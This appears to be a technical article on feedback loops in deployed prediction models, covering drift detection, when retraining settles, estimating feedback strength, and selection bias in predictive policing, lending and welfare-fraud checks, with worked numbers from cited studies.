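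Other detectors track the model's errors, which feedback can reduce. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* compares two common detectors on simulated streams with self-fulfilling predictions. DDM, which signals drift when the error rate rises, missed the drift in every scenario because self-fulfilling predictions need not become less accurate and sometimes become more accurate. ADWIN, which tracked the data instead, detected all but the weakest feedback when the deployed model was a simple threshold rule. But ADWIN also detects drift from outside causes, so its alarms don't show whether feedback is responsible.

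Errors can also rise because a model is useful, as with the pupils who graduate because their school acted on a prediction. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of monitoring that allow for this. In its example, a hospital predicts which patients will be readmitted within 30 days, and clinicians book follow-up appointments for those at high risk.

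Feng and colleagues predict each patient's risk with and without a follow-up appointment. They check each prediction against patients who were treated that way, correcting for how clinicians chose who got an appointment. In their simulations, a monitor without this correction was the fastest to detect a real change that affected all patients, but among the slowest in other settings. The most sensitive of the corrected methods checked whether predicted risks were too extreme for any subgroup. Assigning follow-up at random sped up detection when the change affected patients who had an appointment, but slowed it when the change affected patients without one, because randomisation left fewer patients in that group.

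### When retraining is the right repair

Retraining on new data can work well when the drift comes from changes in the world. Williams and colleagues trained a model to predict, from information available at triage, whether a patient would be admitted. They used 133,814 visits to an emergency department in Western Australia in 2016 and 2017. They tested the model on another 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023, quarter by quarter, and compared a fixed version with versions retrained every three or six months.

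One of the main measures was AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen admitted patient a higher score than a randomly chosen discharged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The fixed model averaged 0.875, and the model retrained every six months averaged 0.893. Retraining every quarter averaged 0.892, so the extra runs didn't improve AUROC.

Retraining made more difference to the number of beds a hospital would plan for. The fixed model's forecast of daily admissions was off by 7.4 beds on average, compared with 4 to 4.5 for the retrained versions. Tracking AUROC alone would not have revealed this problem. The fixed model's average AUROC was higher in 2018–2023 than in its training period, while its bed error had risen from almost zero. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it stays the same if all the predicted probabilities become too high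 or too low.

Bed error grew over the six years even with retraining. Each retraining run used all the data collected so far, and Williams and colleagues suggest that this gave too little weight to large recent changes. The worst quarter was early 2022, during the state's first major COVID-19 wave.

The simulation replayed historical records and no staff acted on the predictions, so the model had no effect on its data and all the drift came from outside. A hospital that used such forecasts to open beds or divert patients could change who gets admitted, and this study gives no evidence on how retraining would behave in that case.

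### Loops with some outside data

As a formula, Lee and Zrnic's blend of model-driven and outside data is:

data = (1 − m) × data that respond to the deployed model + m × outside data

An outside share of m provably reduces the worst-case shrinking factor from εβ/γ to (1 − m)εβ/γ. If the factor is 1.5 without outside data, nothing guarantees that the loop will settle. If half the data come from outside, the factor falls to 0.75, which is below 1, so the loop is guaranteed to settle. When the outside share varies over time, the guarantee depends on its lowest value.

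A loop that settles because of outside data can still produce poor predictions. In the watch-time example, suppose the signal is 2 minutes and b is 1.5, so the predictions would grow without limit if the model influenced every view. If it has no influence on half of the views, average watch time is 2 + 0.75 × prediction, and retraining settles at 8 minutes. The views that the model influences then last 14 minutes on average, and the others last 2. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart predicts 8 minutes for both, which matches the overall average but is 6 minutes too low for the influenced views and 6 minutes too high for the others.

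Outside data may also keep changing, which moves the stable point. Each retraining closes only part of the gap between the model and the stable point. With a factor of 0.75, retraining removes at least a quarter of the gap each round, so if the stable point moves by one unit per round, the gap levels off at four units or less. With a factor of 0.95, it could reach 20 units. Retraining can track slow change because the stable point moves little between rounds. If the world changes quickly and unpredictably, each new model fits conditions that have already passed.

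Lee and Zrnic tested this in a simulation based on credit records, with invented rules for how applicants react to the model. A larger share of outside data helped retraining stay close to the stable point when that data came from a fixed source, but made retraining do worse when the source changed at random every round.

Changing the mixture can also move the stable point. Lee and Zrnic bound this movement using one term for how fast the outside data change and another for how much m changes between rounds. A lender that suddenly adds a large outside dataset could therefore set off a drift alarm even though no borrower is behaving differently.

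### Estimating feedback from past versions

The estimate of b from three successive models comes from Hardt, and it assumes that the signal and the feedback stay constant. With a signal of 2 and b at 0.5, retraining produces predictions of 2, 3 and 3.5. The signal contributes the same amount to each prediction, so subtracting one prediction from the next cancels it out. The two changes are 1 and 0.5, and their ratio gives the feedback strength:

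b = (3.5 − 3) / (3 − 2) = 0.5

If training uses a regularization penalty, the operator multiplies this ratio by 1 + d. Without a penalty, the signal is 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the stable point is 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4. The operator can then deploy the stable model without waiting for more rounds. If feedback differs between types of case, the same calculation works for each type separately.

The method fails if the world changes between rounds. Suppose the signal rises from 2 to 2.5 before the last retraining. The third prediction is then 2.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 4, so both changes are 1 and the formula gives b = 1, which would mean the loop never settles. If the signal falls to 1.5 instead, the third prediction is 3, so the last change is 0 and the formula gives b = 0, which would mean there is no feedback.

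A model that has no influence on its data can also produce the original three predictions. If b is 0 and the signal moves from 2 to 3 to 3.5, retraining gives 2, 3 and 3.5, and the formula again gives 0.5. No analysis of these predictions alone can distinguish the two cases.

Sampling noise is a further difficulty because Hardt's result assumes unlimited data. As a real loop settles, the changes between model versions shrink until the formula divides one small random difference by another. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) prove a central limit theorem for models trained under feedback, which lets operators calculate confidence intervals. These intervals can help show whether a change is larger than chance would explain, but not what caused it.

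### Varying what is deployed

An operator can separate feedback from changes in the world by deploying different predictions at the same time. Suppose a platform raises its predicted watch times by one minute for a random half of its viewers and ranks videos accordingly. Both halves are exposed to the same news, seasons and competing platforms, so the difference in their average watch time estimates b even if the signal is changing. This works only if the two halves don't affect each other, which rules out cases like drivers on the same roads.

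Lee and Zrnic use a similar split to search for the optimal model. Their algorithm shifts the model's parameters slightly in a random direction for half the population and in the opposite direction for the other half, then moves towards the version with the lower loss. Each comparison tests only one direction, and the guarantee weakens as the number of parameters grows.

Larger variations in predictions make feedback easier to measure. In a simulation with yes-or-no outcomes, *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) deploys the most extreme predictions at random for the first four rounds to learn how outcomes respond. Later predictions quickly approach the values the theory gives, but few hospitals or lenders could use random, extreme predictions on people. The test also varies predictions over time rather than between people, so a change in the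 world during those four rounds could distort the result.

Small variations can cause little disruption, even in a live system. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes a company that randomly swapped search results on a site where customers contact professionals. The average effect on contacts and matches was small. The experiment also showed that a result's position mattered much less than the company had estimated from its earlier records. Such records can mislead because a result may get more clicks for being near the top, but may also be there because customers prefer it. The company had therefore been overvaluing professionals in low positions and undervaluing those in high ones.

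### Measuring a platform's influence from outside

Researchers can also measure how a platform steers people without its cooperation. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly rearranged participants' Google and Bing results. Over five months, they collected about 57,000 searches from more than 80 participants. Moving Google's first result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension also added adverts or shopping boxes, on searches where these naturally appear, clicks fell by 66%. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to running similar experiments on social media, using an extension that captures posts, then rescores and reorders them.

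These percentages show only how position affects clicks. Calculating b would also require knowing how far a higher predicted click rate moves a result up the page. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that a search engine's power over a website depends on both its effect on clicks and its share of the site's traffic. If a shop gets half its visitors from Google, losing 66% of those visitors would reduce its total by about a third.

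When an experiment isn't possible, past data sometimes contain a useful comparison. *Performative Power* (2022) draws on an earlier study of search advertising that used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. Showing an advert in the first slot instead of the second produced 0.0048 more clicks per showing, a rise of 21%. Such estimates are reliable only if the cases on either side of the cut-off are otherwise alike.

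Experiments on clicks measure only the immediate response. Measuring lasting changes, such as the new accounts that people kept following in the X experiment, requires a longer trial.

The people in a trial may also respond differently from everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) count how many people in a sample changed their behaviour because of the predictions, such as drivers who took another route, and use that share to estimate the response in the whole population. In their worst case, people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population makes them false, so the model looks much better in the pilot than after full release.

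German employment records illustrate the theory. A prediction of long-term unemployment can lead to a place on a training course, and the more people job centres assign to training, the weaker the guarantee that a model trained on the sample will work elsewhere. When an agency uses its predictions to help people, it therefore becomes harder to learn about the population from those predictions.

### Testing for model-caused drift

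*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* proposes CheckerBoard, a direct test for drift caused by the model. For some or all cases, CheckerBoard replaces the model's predictions with its own. It divides the range of one feature into blocks and predicts 1 in some and 0 in others, regardless of the correct answer. After a set number of cases, usually 1,000 in the experiments, it swaps the 1s and 0s. If a prediction attracts or deters similar cases, the number of those cases should rise or fall with the swaps. A statistical test then compares how the numbers changed under correct and incorrect predictions.

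In simulations, the test detected feedback more often when the feedback was stronger or the periods between swaps were longer. When there was no feedback, it raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs. Outside drift did little harm unless sudden changes happened more often than the swaps. Gradual drift could still make the test give wrong results if a cluster of cases moved from one block to another within a single period.

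Its developers also added artificial feedback to three existing datasets. Detection was nearly perfect for loans and drinking water, except when feedback was very weak. It failed completely for credit-card fraud, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. They had no real dataset with known model-caused drift to test it on.

The test requires deliberately wrong predictions for real cases. That may be tolerable for a small share of film recommendations but not for medical diagnoses. The test also works poorly once a loop has settled, because the mix of new cases no longer changes even though the feedback remains. An operator should therefore run it early, before the deployed model has shaped the data. A positive result shows that feedback exists but does not give a value for b.

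### Systems that diagnose before they repair

Some systems try to find the cause of a problem before choosing a repair. In *Self-Healing Machine Learning* (2024), Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues argue that standard retraining ignores why a model got worse. For example, if a faulty sensor scrambles most of the labels in a batch, retraining on that batch is worse than doing nothing.

The system has four stages: monitoring, diagnosis, adaptation and testing. When a drift detector fires, a language model receives a statistical summary of the data before and after the change. It suggests possible causes, with evidence for each, and then repairs. In one example, it diagnosed data-entry errors because the new records included a negative insulin level. The system tries the repairs on recent data and adopts one only if it does better than the unchanged model.

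Rauba and colleagues tested the system on simulated diabetes records. They changed how patients' characteristics related to the disease and corrupted some of the data at the same time. The table shows accuracy when three columns of the data were corrupted.

| Method | 5% of values corrupted | 20% of values corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 44% | 46% |
| Training a new model | 69% | 61% |
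| Self-healing | 90% | 70% |

The system found some corrupt values, removed the affected records and retrained on the rest. On five other datasets with artificial corruption, it beat training a new model by 2 to 23 percentage points. It also handled false alarms better, because it had the option of changing nothing.

The experiments covered corrupted data and outside shifts but not drift caused by the model itself. Such drift would undermine the system's final check, because that check uses data collected under the old model. In the earlier watch-time example, the check would favour removing the penalty that keeps the loop stable.

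Diagnosis would be harder too. A negative insulin level is visible in the data, but feedback and outside drift can both produce predictions of 2, 3 and 3.5. A self-healing system for a feedback loop would need more evidence, such as a release log and the results of a randomised comparison, and would have to include the model itself in its list of possible causes.

### What to do when a drift alarm fires

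An operator can take these steps before allowing a retraining run. The calculation in step 5 assumes that feedback is roughly linear, as in Hardt's rule.

1. **Check for broken data.** Look for missing columns, impossible values and changed units. If these explain the alarm, repair the data pipeline and leave the model alone.

2. **Find out what changed and when.** Check the inputs, the error rate, the calibration and the set of cases with known outcomes. Compare the timing with the release log. Drift that begins soon after a release suggests that the model caused it, but the world may have changed in the same week.

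3. **Trace the possible feedback.** Use the table of routes given earlier. If the model's decisions have no way to reach the data, treat the drift as outside drift and retrain. If the world is changing quickly, consider giving recent data more weight.

4. **If a route exists, compare cases over the same period.** Use randomly varied predictions or a holdout set, a group of cases that staff handle without the model. Drift that is equally large in both groups probably comes from outside. The model probably caused any extra drift among the cases it influenced.

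5. **Estimate whether retraining will settle.** Calculate (1 − m) × b / (1 + d), using the strongest feedback in any group and allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. If the result is safely between −1 and 1, retraining should settle, and the operator can work out where and decide whether those predictions are acceptable. If it is below −1, try smaller updates. If it is above 1, strengthen the penalty or weaken the feedback before retraining.

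6. **If no comparison is available, pause automatic retraining.** Ask someone to review the case, and start a small randomised trial if it is safe and ethical. Keep the pause short, because a model left unchanged during outside drift can get steadily worse, as the emergency department's bed forecasts did.

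## Correcting for data collected only where the model chose to look

When a model decides which cases people check, its training data can be misleading overall even if every record is accurate. Police patrols are the best-studied example. Officers record more crime in the places they visit, so software that plans patrols from those records is learning partly from where it previously sent officers.

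### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold patrol-planning software to US police departments. The algorithm divides a city into small squares and predicts a crime rate for each by adding an extra amount for every recent crime there to the square's background rate. Each extra amount fades with time, like the risk of aftershocks following an earthquake. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of recorded crimes.

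To judge the predictions, Lum and Isaac estimated drug crime without police data, by combining a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics with a national health survey on drug use. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police records showed about 200 times more drug arrests in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than outside them.

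They then ran the algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. The algorithm reproduced a pattern already in the records, without any feedback.

In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac added the feedback by increasing recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols. They included the extra crimes in the data for later days. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and untargeted places was larger than in the run without the extra crimes. Lum and Isaac assumed the 20% increase and did not measure how much more crime Oakland's officers would have found.

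Critics of the study objected that drug users may not take drugs where they live, and that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the study used drug crime because health surveys offer an independent check on police data. The feedback result doesn't depend on that check. If patrols find extra crime, the records become unrepresentative even if they started out representative. The Markup (2021) points out that the study used none of PredPol's predictions, so its results are evidence about a published algorithm, not about a police force that used it.

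### An urn that sends out patrols

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to a model simple enough to solve. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

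The model's assumptions favor the police, since the officer is unprejudiced and finds crime at exactly the true rate in whichever area the draw selects.

Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate. If 60% of the balls are red, the officer visits A on 60% of days and, on average, 60% of the new balls are red too. Nothing pulls the proportion back towards the correct 50%. It changes by chance early on, when a single ball makes a noticeable difference, and then settles. Ensign and colleagues show that the final proportion is a random draw from a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1, whose shape depends only on the starting counts.

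With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely, so there is a one-in-five chance that one area ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. With 60 red balls and 40 black ones at the start, A's final share averages 60% and usually falls between 50% and 70%. An old imbalance in the records therefore tends to persist, however many years of new data the officer collects.

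Now suppose that a visit finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. The correct share of patrols for B is 11/21, or 52.4%. If x is B's current share of the balls, its expected share of the new ones is:

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

| B's share of patrols | B's share of new records |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 52.4% | 54.8% |
| 60% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 90.8% |
| 100% | 100% |

B's share of the new records is higher than its share of the existing ones until it reaches 100%. Its share of the urn rises past the correct value because B gains records both from having slightly more crime and from getting more visits. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all patrols go to B with probability 1.

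The proof shows the long-run outcome but not how long it takes to get there. If the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, and the urn keeps every record, A's count grows roughly as B's count to the power 10/11. For A to fall from level with B to a tenth of B's count, B's count would have to grow by a factor of 100 billion. If B had twice as much crime as A, a factor of 100 would be enough. Two areas as similar as 10% and 11% would therefore take far longer to separate than any police force will exist, unless the system discards old records, which gives new ones more weight.

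Real systems discard old records, so Ensign and colleagues removed each ball with a 1% chance per round when they ran the urn on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They compared the two areas with the most recorded drug crime, which had starting counts of 609 and 379. Estimated drug use implied 3.69 and 2.82 crimes a day. In proportion to those rates, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share converged to 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

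They also simulated PredPol's algorithm, retraining it on the previous 180 days of data and choosing between the two areas at random in proportion to its predictions. Over 300 simulated years, the results did not converge on the true rates. They varied wildly from one run to another, and an operator watching one city would see only one run. The urn model also failed, but it moved steadily to 100%.

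### Why residents' reports help but don't cure it

Most crime records don't depend on a patrol being present. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports, and police at the scene about 6%. In the urn model, residents' reports add balls for both areas every day, wherever the officer goes. This outside data stops either area from disappearing from the urn.

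Residents' crime reports do not remove the error, because each patrol still adds discovered crimes only to the area it visits. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for where the urn settles when it contains both reported and discovered crimes. The table uses this formula with equal weight on each, assuming that residents report crime at the true rate.

| Areas compared | Correct share for the busier area | Discovered crime only | Discovered and reported crime |
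|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates of 10% and 11% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| Oakland's two busiest areas | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |

Under these assumptions, reports remove most of the error. The remaining error grows as discovered crime gets more weight or as the areas differ more, but shrinks again when nearly all the crime is in one area. In the simulations, PredPol's algorithm remained vulnerable to feedback even with many reports.

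The weak point is the assumption about reporting. If two areas have equal crime but people in one report half as much of it, the other will look twice as dangerous, with or without a feedback loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and others that used only victims' reports. In that simulation, districts where people reported less got fewer predicted hotspots than their actual crime justified.

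Policing can also change how much people report, so the model's decisions can influence reports too. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites a Milwaukee study that estimated minority neighbourhoods made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police beat Frank Jude.

### Filtering records by how often police visit

The repair proposed by Ensign and colleagues is to discard discovered crimes more often in places that police visit more often. Suppose that patrols go to A 90% of the time and to B 10% of the time, and that every visit to either area finds one crime. Ten visits then produce nine records for A and one for B. The filter discards each of A's records with a 90% chance and each of B's with a 10% chance:

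- A keeps 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 records on average.
- B keeps 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 records on average.

The areas now look equal, as they should. In the urn, the officer draws a second ball after finding a crime and adds another ball of the first one's colour only if the second is the other colour. If p is A's share of the balls, the chance of adding a ball for A is p × (A's crime rate) × (1 − p), and for B it is (1 − p) × (B's crime rate) × p. Both contain the factor p(1 − p), so A and B gain balls in proportion to their crime rates alone.

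Weighting makes the same correction without discarding any records. Each record gets a weight of one divided by the chance of the visit that produced it, a method survey statisticians call Horvitz–Thompson estimation. In the example, A's nine records count as 9 / 0.9 = 10 and B's single record as 1 / 0.1 = 10.

In the simulations of Ensign and colleagues, filtering brought the urn to the correct shares. PredPol's algorithm also fluctuated around the correct shares after filtering, but with a lot of noise. The filter changes only the input data, so a police force could apply it without access to the vendor's code. It must apply only to crimes that patrols discovered, since residents' reports did not depend on a patrol's visit. The database therefore has to record how each crime came to light.

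Neither method works for a place that police never visit. Patrols discover no crimes there for the filter to keep, and weighting would require dividing by zero. If all visits go to A, the filter also discards every record from A, so the model learns nothing from patrols.

Many systems create this situation because they rank places and send patrols to those at the top. In the city that Jabri studied in *Algorithmic Policing* (2023), PredPol selected the 24 highest-risk boxes in each district for every shift, so on a given shift a box was either certain to be selected or had no chance of it. Ensign and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing where to patrol at random, in proportion to predicted crime. To use their repair, a police force would have to change how it assigns patrols as well as how it processes records, and log each place's chance of selection.

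The repair also assumes that doubling the patrols doubles the crimes they find. In Semsar and colleagues' simulation, each officer in a neighbourhood has a 50% chance of detecting a given crime, so one officer detects half of all crimes and three detect 87.5%. Weighting by the number of officers would divide the 87.5% by three and make the heavily patrolled neighbourhood look much safer than it is. The correct calculation divides by the chance of detecting a crime, which a police force would have to estimate.

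Ensign and colleagues warn that their filtering method might fail if discovered and reported crime don't follow the true crime rates. The method corrects for how often officers patrol an area, but not for what they choose to record there.

### Other simulated cities

Feedback can create hotspots where none exist. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, scattered crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 squares and let a PredPol-style algorithm direct the patrols. Hotspots still formed, which Chapman and colleagues attribute to the choice of an algorithm that assumes crimes trigger others nearby. Semsar and colleagues doubt this explanation, pointing out that only ten places received patrols, so almost any ranking would have produced hotspots, and that none formed when Chapman and colleagues removed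 the feedback.

Replacing an algorithm with an older method may not make policing fairer. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore under eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting, and compared PredPol's algorithm with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers where recorded crime is densest. PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five. But its bias grew faster, so the ranking might reverse over a longer period. In some settings, the loop sent more police to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. The direction of the bias depends on the city and its records, so it can't be assumed in advance.

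### What happened in deployed systems

The main field trial took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed its arrest records. Brantingham co-founded PredPol. Every day, officers received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm selected the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst selected them on the others. The officers did not know whether the algorithm or the analyst had selected the boxes they were given.

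The ethnic mix of arrests didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. There were many more arrests inside the algorithm's boxes, but also more crime:

| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per crime, analyst | Arrests per crime, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
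| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

The trial compared an algorithm with an analyst. If both sent officers to the same over-policed neighbourhoods, the ethnic mix of arrests would be the same under each and still be unfair. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether arrests were biased in the first place.

The trial also did not test a long-running loop. The two methods alternated at random within the same division, so the analyst could later use crimes recorded on algorithm days, and the algorithm could use those recorded on analyst days. Any bias that built up in the shared records could have affected both. The algorithm worked from reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which mostly come from the public. No division took part for more than eight months. To test for a loop, researchers would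 need to assign whole areas to one method for years, let each area's model retrain only on its own records, and track whether patrols became more concentrated than an independent measure of crime could justify.

Isaac, who co-wrote the Oakland study, disputes the Los Angeles finding. He divided arrests by each group's population and found a significant rise in arrests of Black people inside the algorithm's boxes. But dividing by population doesn't change the ratio of algorithm-day to analyst-day arrests within a group, so it adds no information about whether the algorithm changed the racial mix of arrests. Some of the counts are also tiny, and the rise in Foothill was from two arrests to nine. His objection to using arrests as the outcome is stronger, because a large share of arrests in these divisions were for offences such as loitering and drug possession, which the algorithm was not predicting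 and where officers have more discretion.

Jabri's study gives better evidence of what happens inside a patrol box. It covers a US jurisdiction of more than a million people, which Jabri agreed not to name. In November 2019, the police added two types of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used, which changed the boxes on officers' maps. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers received with similar ones that they no longer saw.

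Putting a box on the map reduced serious property and violent crime there by about three incidents per 1,000 box-shifts, or roughly 30%, and crime did not appear to move to neighbouring boxes. Calls about gunshots rose, and recorded traffic incidents may have risen too, though the evidence for the traffic increase is weaker. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, while arrests of Black people did not clearly change, so the racial gap widened. Jabri had no data on where officers went and inferred their presence from the maps.

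Feedback can therefore run in opposite directions within one model. The prediction becomes self-defeating when patrols prevent burglaries, and self-fulfilling when they lead to more gunshot calls. The software in this jurisdiction used both kinds of crime as inputs. Jabri concludes that the choice of crime types determines the direction of the loop, and warns most about minor offences that officers find only where they patrol.

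Prevention also makes residents' reports harder to use. Suppose two areas, A and B, would each have 10 reported crimes a week without patrols, and a patrol cuts this by 30% on the days it is present. If the patrol is in A on 90% of days and in B on 10%, residents will report an average of 7.3 crimes a week in A and 9.7 in B. The reports now make B look more dangerous, although the two areas have the same underlying risk.

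None of these field studies could have shown runaway feedback in a deployed system, because none followed a model through repeated retraining with an independent measure of crime. The evidence that patrols can produce such feedback is a proof about an urn model and several simulations. Better evidence may be slow to arrive. The Markup attributes the shortage of independent reviews to companies not releasing their raw data. The National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) reports that police forces have ended or redesigned many of the early programmes while building prediction into their everyday systems.

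### Lending: errors that no loan can correct

The urn model goes wrong because it counts crimes without dividing by visits. A lender usually avoids this mistake because it knows both how many loans it made and how many defaulted, so it can calculate a default rate for every group it lends to. It can't do this for the groups it rejects, because it never sees whether they would have repaid.

Suppose a repaid loan earns $100 and a default costs $1,000, so lending pays if fewer than about 9% of borrowers default. The lender makes 20 loans to people with short credit histories. The true default rate for this group is 8% but, by bad luck, five of the 20 borrowers default. The model estimates a rate of 25%, so the lender stops lending to the group and collects no more data that could correct the estimate.

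If the lender instead wrongly thinks a risky group is safe, it keeps lending to them, and the defaults soon show up in its records. Because retraining corrects undue optimism but not undue pessimism, the lender's remaining errors will, over time, mostly be about people it rejects.

A lender can break the deadlock by deliberately approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject. Accidental recommendations had the same effect in Pagan and colleagues' simulation.

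If our lender approves 100 people with short credit histories and 8% default, it earns $9,200 from repaid loans and loses $8,000 on defaults, a profit of $1,200. If the model was right and 25% default, the lender loses $17,500 to find that out. If the true rate is 8%, a hundred loans would be enough to show that 25% is far too high, but not that the rate is below the break-even point of about 9%, because the estimate could easily come out anywhere from 3% to 13%. Narrowing that range to about one point either side would take around 3,000 loans.

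A default also harms the borrower. The lender could reduce this harm by offering smaller loans or by testing only applicants just below the cut-off. It would then learn less, because people may repay small loans more reliably, and results for applicants near the cut-off reveal little about those far below it.

Lenders can also estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice known as *reject inference*. The simplest version assumes that they would have repaid at the same rate as accepted applicants with similar records. This costs almost nothing and puts no borrower at risk. It fails if staff used information that isn't in the records to make decisions, or if the lender has never accepted anyone similar. Valdrighi and colleagues' lender, which accepted only one type of applicant, would have no basis for the estimate.

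Reject inference is particularly risky in an automated loop if the model fills in the missing outcomes itself. The model would label a quarter of the rejected applicants with short credit histories as defaulters. The next model would then learn the same 25% default rate from a dataset that appears much larger, so the same error would seem better supported.

### Welfare-fraud checks: the effect of unchecked cases

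An agency that uses a model to choose which benefit claims to investigate can have either the policing problem or the lending problem, depending on how its training data treat people it did not investigate.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 claimants each have irregularities in 5% of claims. The agency checks 300 people in the first group and 100 in the second, and finds 15 and 5 irregularities. If it counts everyone else as honest in the training data, the rates are 1.5% and 0.5%, and the first group looks three times as risky. If it instead divides the irregularities found by the number of people checked, both rates are 5%.

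With the faulty calculation, the result depends on how the agency allocates its 400 checks. If it divides them in proportion to apparent risk, it will check 300 and 100 people again and keep the original imbalance, as in the urn with equal crime rates. If it checks the people with the highest scores, all 400 checks may go to the first group, in which case the second group will have no recorded irregularities and the next model will treat it as safe.

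Dividing the number of findings by the number of checks corrects for some groups being checked more often than others, but it can't supply results for a group that the agency has stopped checking. It also doesn't correct biased findings. If investigators treat a missing form as fraud in one group and as a mistake in another, even a random sample will reproduce that difference.

The city of Rotterdam and the Dutch tax authority have both used risk models to select benefit claimants for checks. Their unfair selections do not by themselves show a feedback loop, because a model trained once on biased investigations can be unfair for years without any feedback. Showing a loop would require records of when each version was trained, which investigations it learned from, and whether an earlier version had selected those cases. Without such records, it is unclear whether either system was retrained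 on its own results.

### What each correction costs

| Method | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks or approvals | Some decisions are worse in the short term, and the people selected bear part of the cost | Slow to learn about rare outcomes |
| Filtering by chance of selection | Discards most of the records from heavily checked places | No help where the chance of selection is zero |
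| Weighting by chance of selection | Estimates can jump when one rare case counts for many | No help where the chance of selection is zero |
| Inference about unseen cases | Little money, but a risk of undetected error | Depends on an assumption that the selected data can't test |

Replacing targeted checks with random ones loses more findings when the model already works well. If the benefits agency's targeted checks find irregularities 15% of the time and random checks 5% of the time, selecting 40 of its 400 checks at random would mean about four fewer findings a round. Those 40 checks would produce only about two findings, so the agency would have to combine many rounds before drawing conclusions about small groups. Random checks also burden people whom the model gave no reason to suspect, which matters more for a police stop or a home visit than for a review of paperwork.

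Weighting makes good use of random checks but can give a few cases enormous influence. If someone had a 1% chance of selection, the result of their check counts a hundred times. A single irregularity could then shift the estimate for a whole group and trigger many new checks. Engineers can cap the weights to prevent this, but a cap brings back some of the original bias. It is better to give every case a reasonable minimum chance of selection, which prevents extreme weights.

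Most operators would do well to select a small share of cases at random, record every case's chance of selection and use those chances to weight the data. They can then fill gaps in the data by inference from similar cases, using the random sample to check the assumptions behind it. They can also test each new model fairly on the random sample, but not on cases the old model chose.

Someone outside the automated pipeline should set the share of cases chosen at random. A pipeline that tunes itself to find the most fraud or lose the least money will cut the random cases first, because they perform worst by that measure.

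## Updating a model whose warnings change the outcome

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will have a serious complication. One group of patients has a 40% risk without treatment, and treatment lowers it to 20%. Doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is at least 30%. The first model learned from records made before it existed, so it correctly predicts 40% for this group. Doctors treat them, and 20% have complications. The next model learns from the records of these treated patients and predicts 20%, so doctors stop treating the group, and 40% have complications.

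| Model version | Predicted risk | Do doctors treat? | Complications per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| 4 | 20% | No | 40 |

The cycle repeats forever, as in the threshold example of Perdomo and colleagues. Complications average 30 per 100 patients over the cycle, compared with 20 if the hospital had kept the first model.

Training on all past records doesn't stop the switching. If each version adds a batch of records the same size as the pre-deployment set, the successive predictions are 40%, 30%, 26.7%, 30%, 28%, 30% and 28.6%. From the third version on, every second prediction falls just below the threshold, so doctors keep starting and stopping treatment even though the predictions appear to be settling near 30%.

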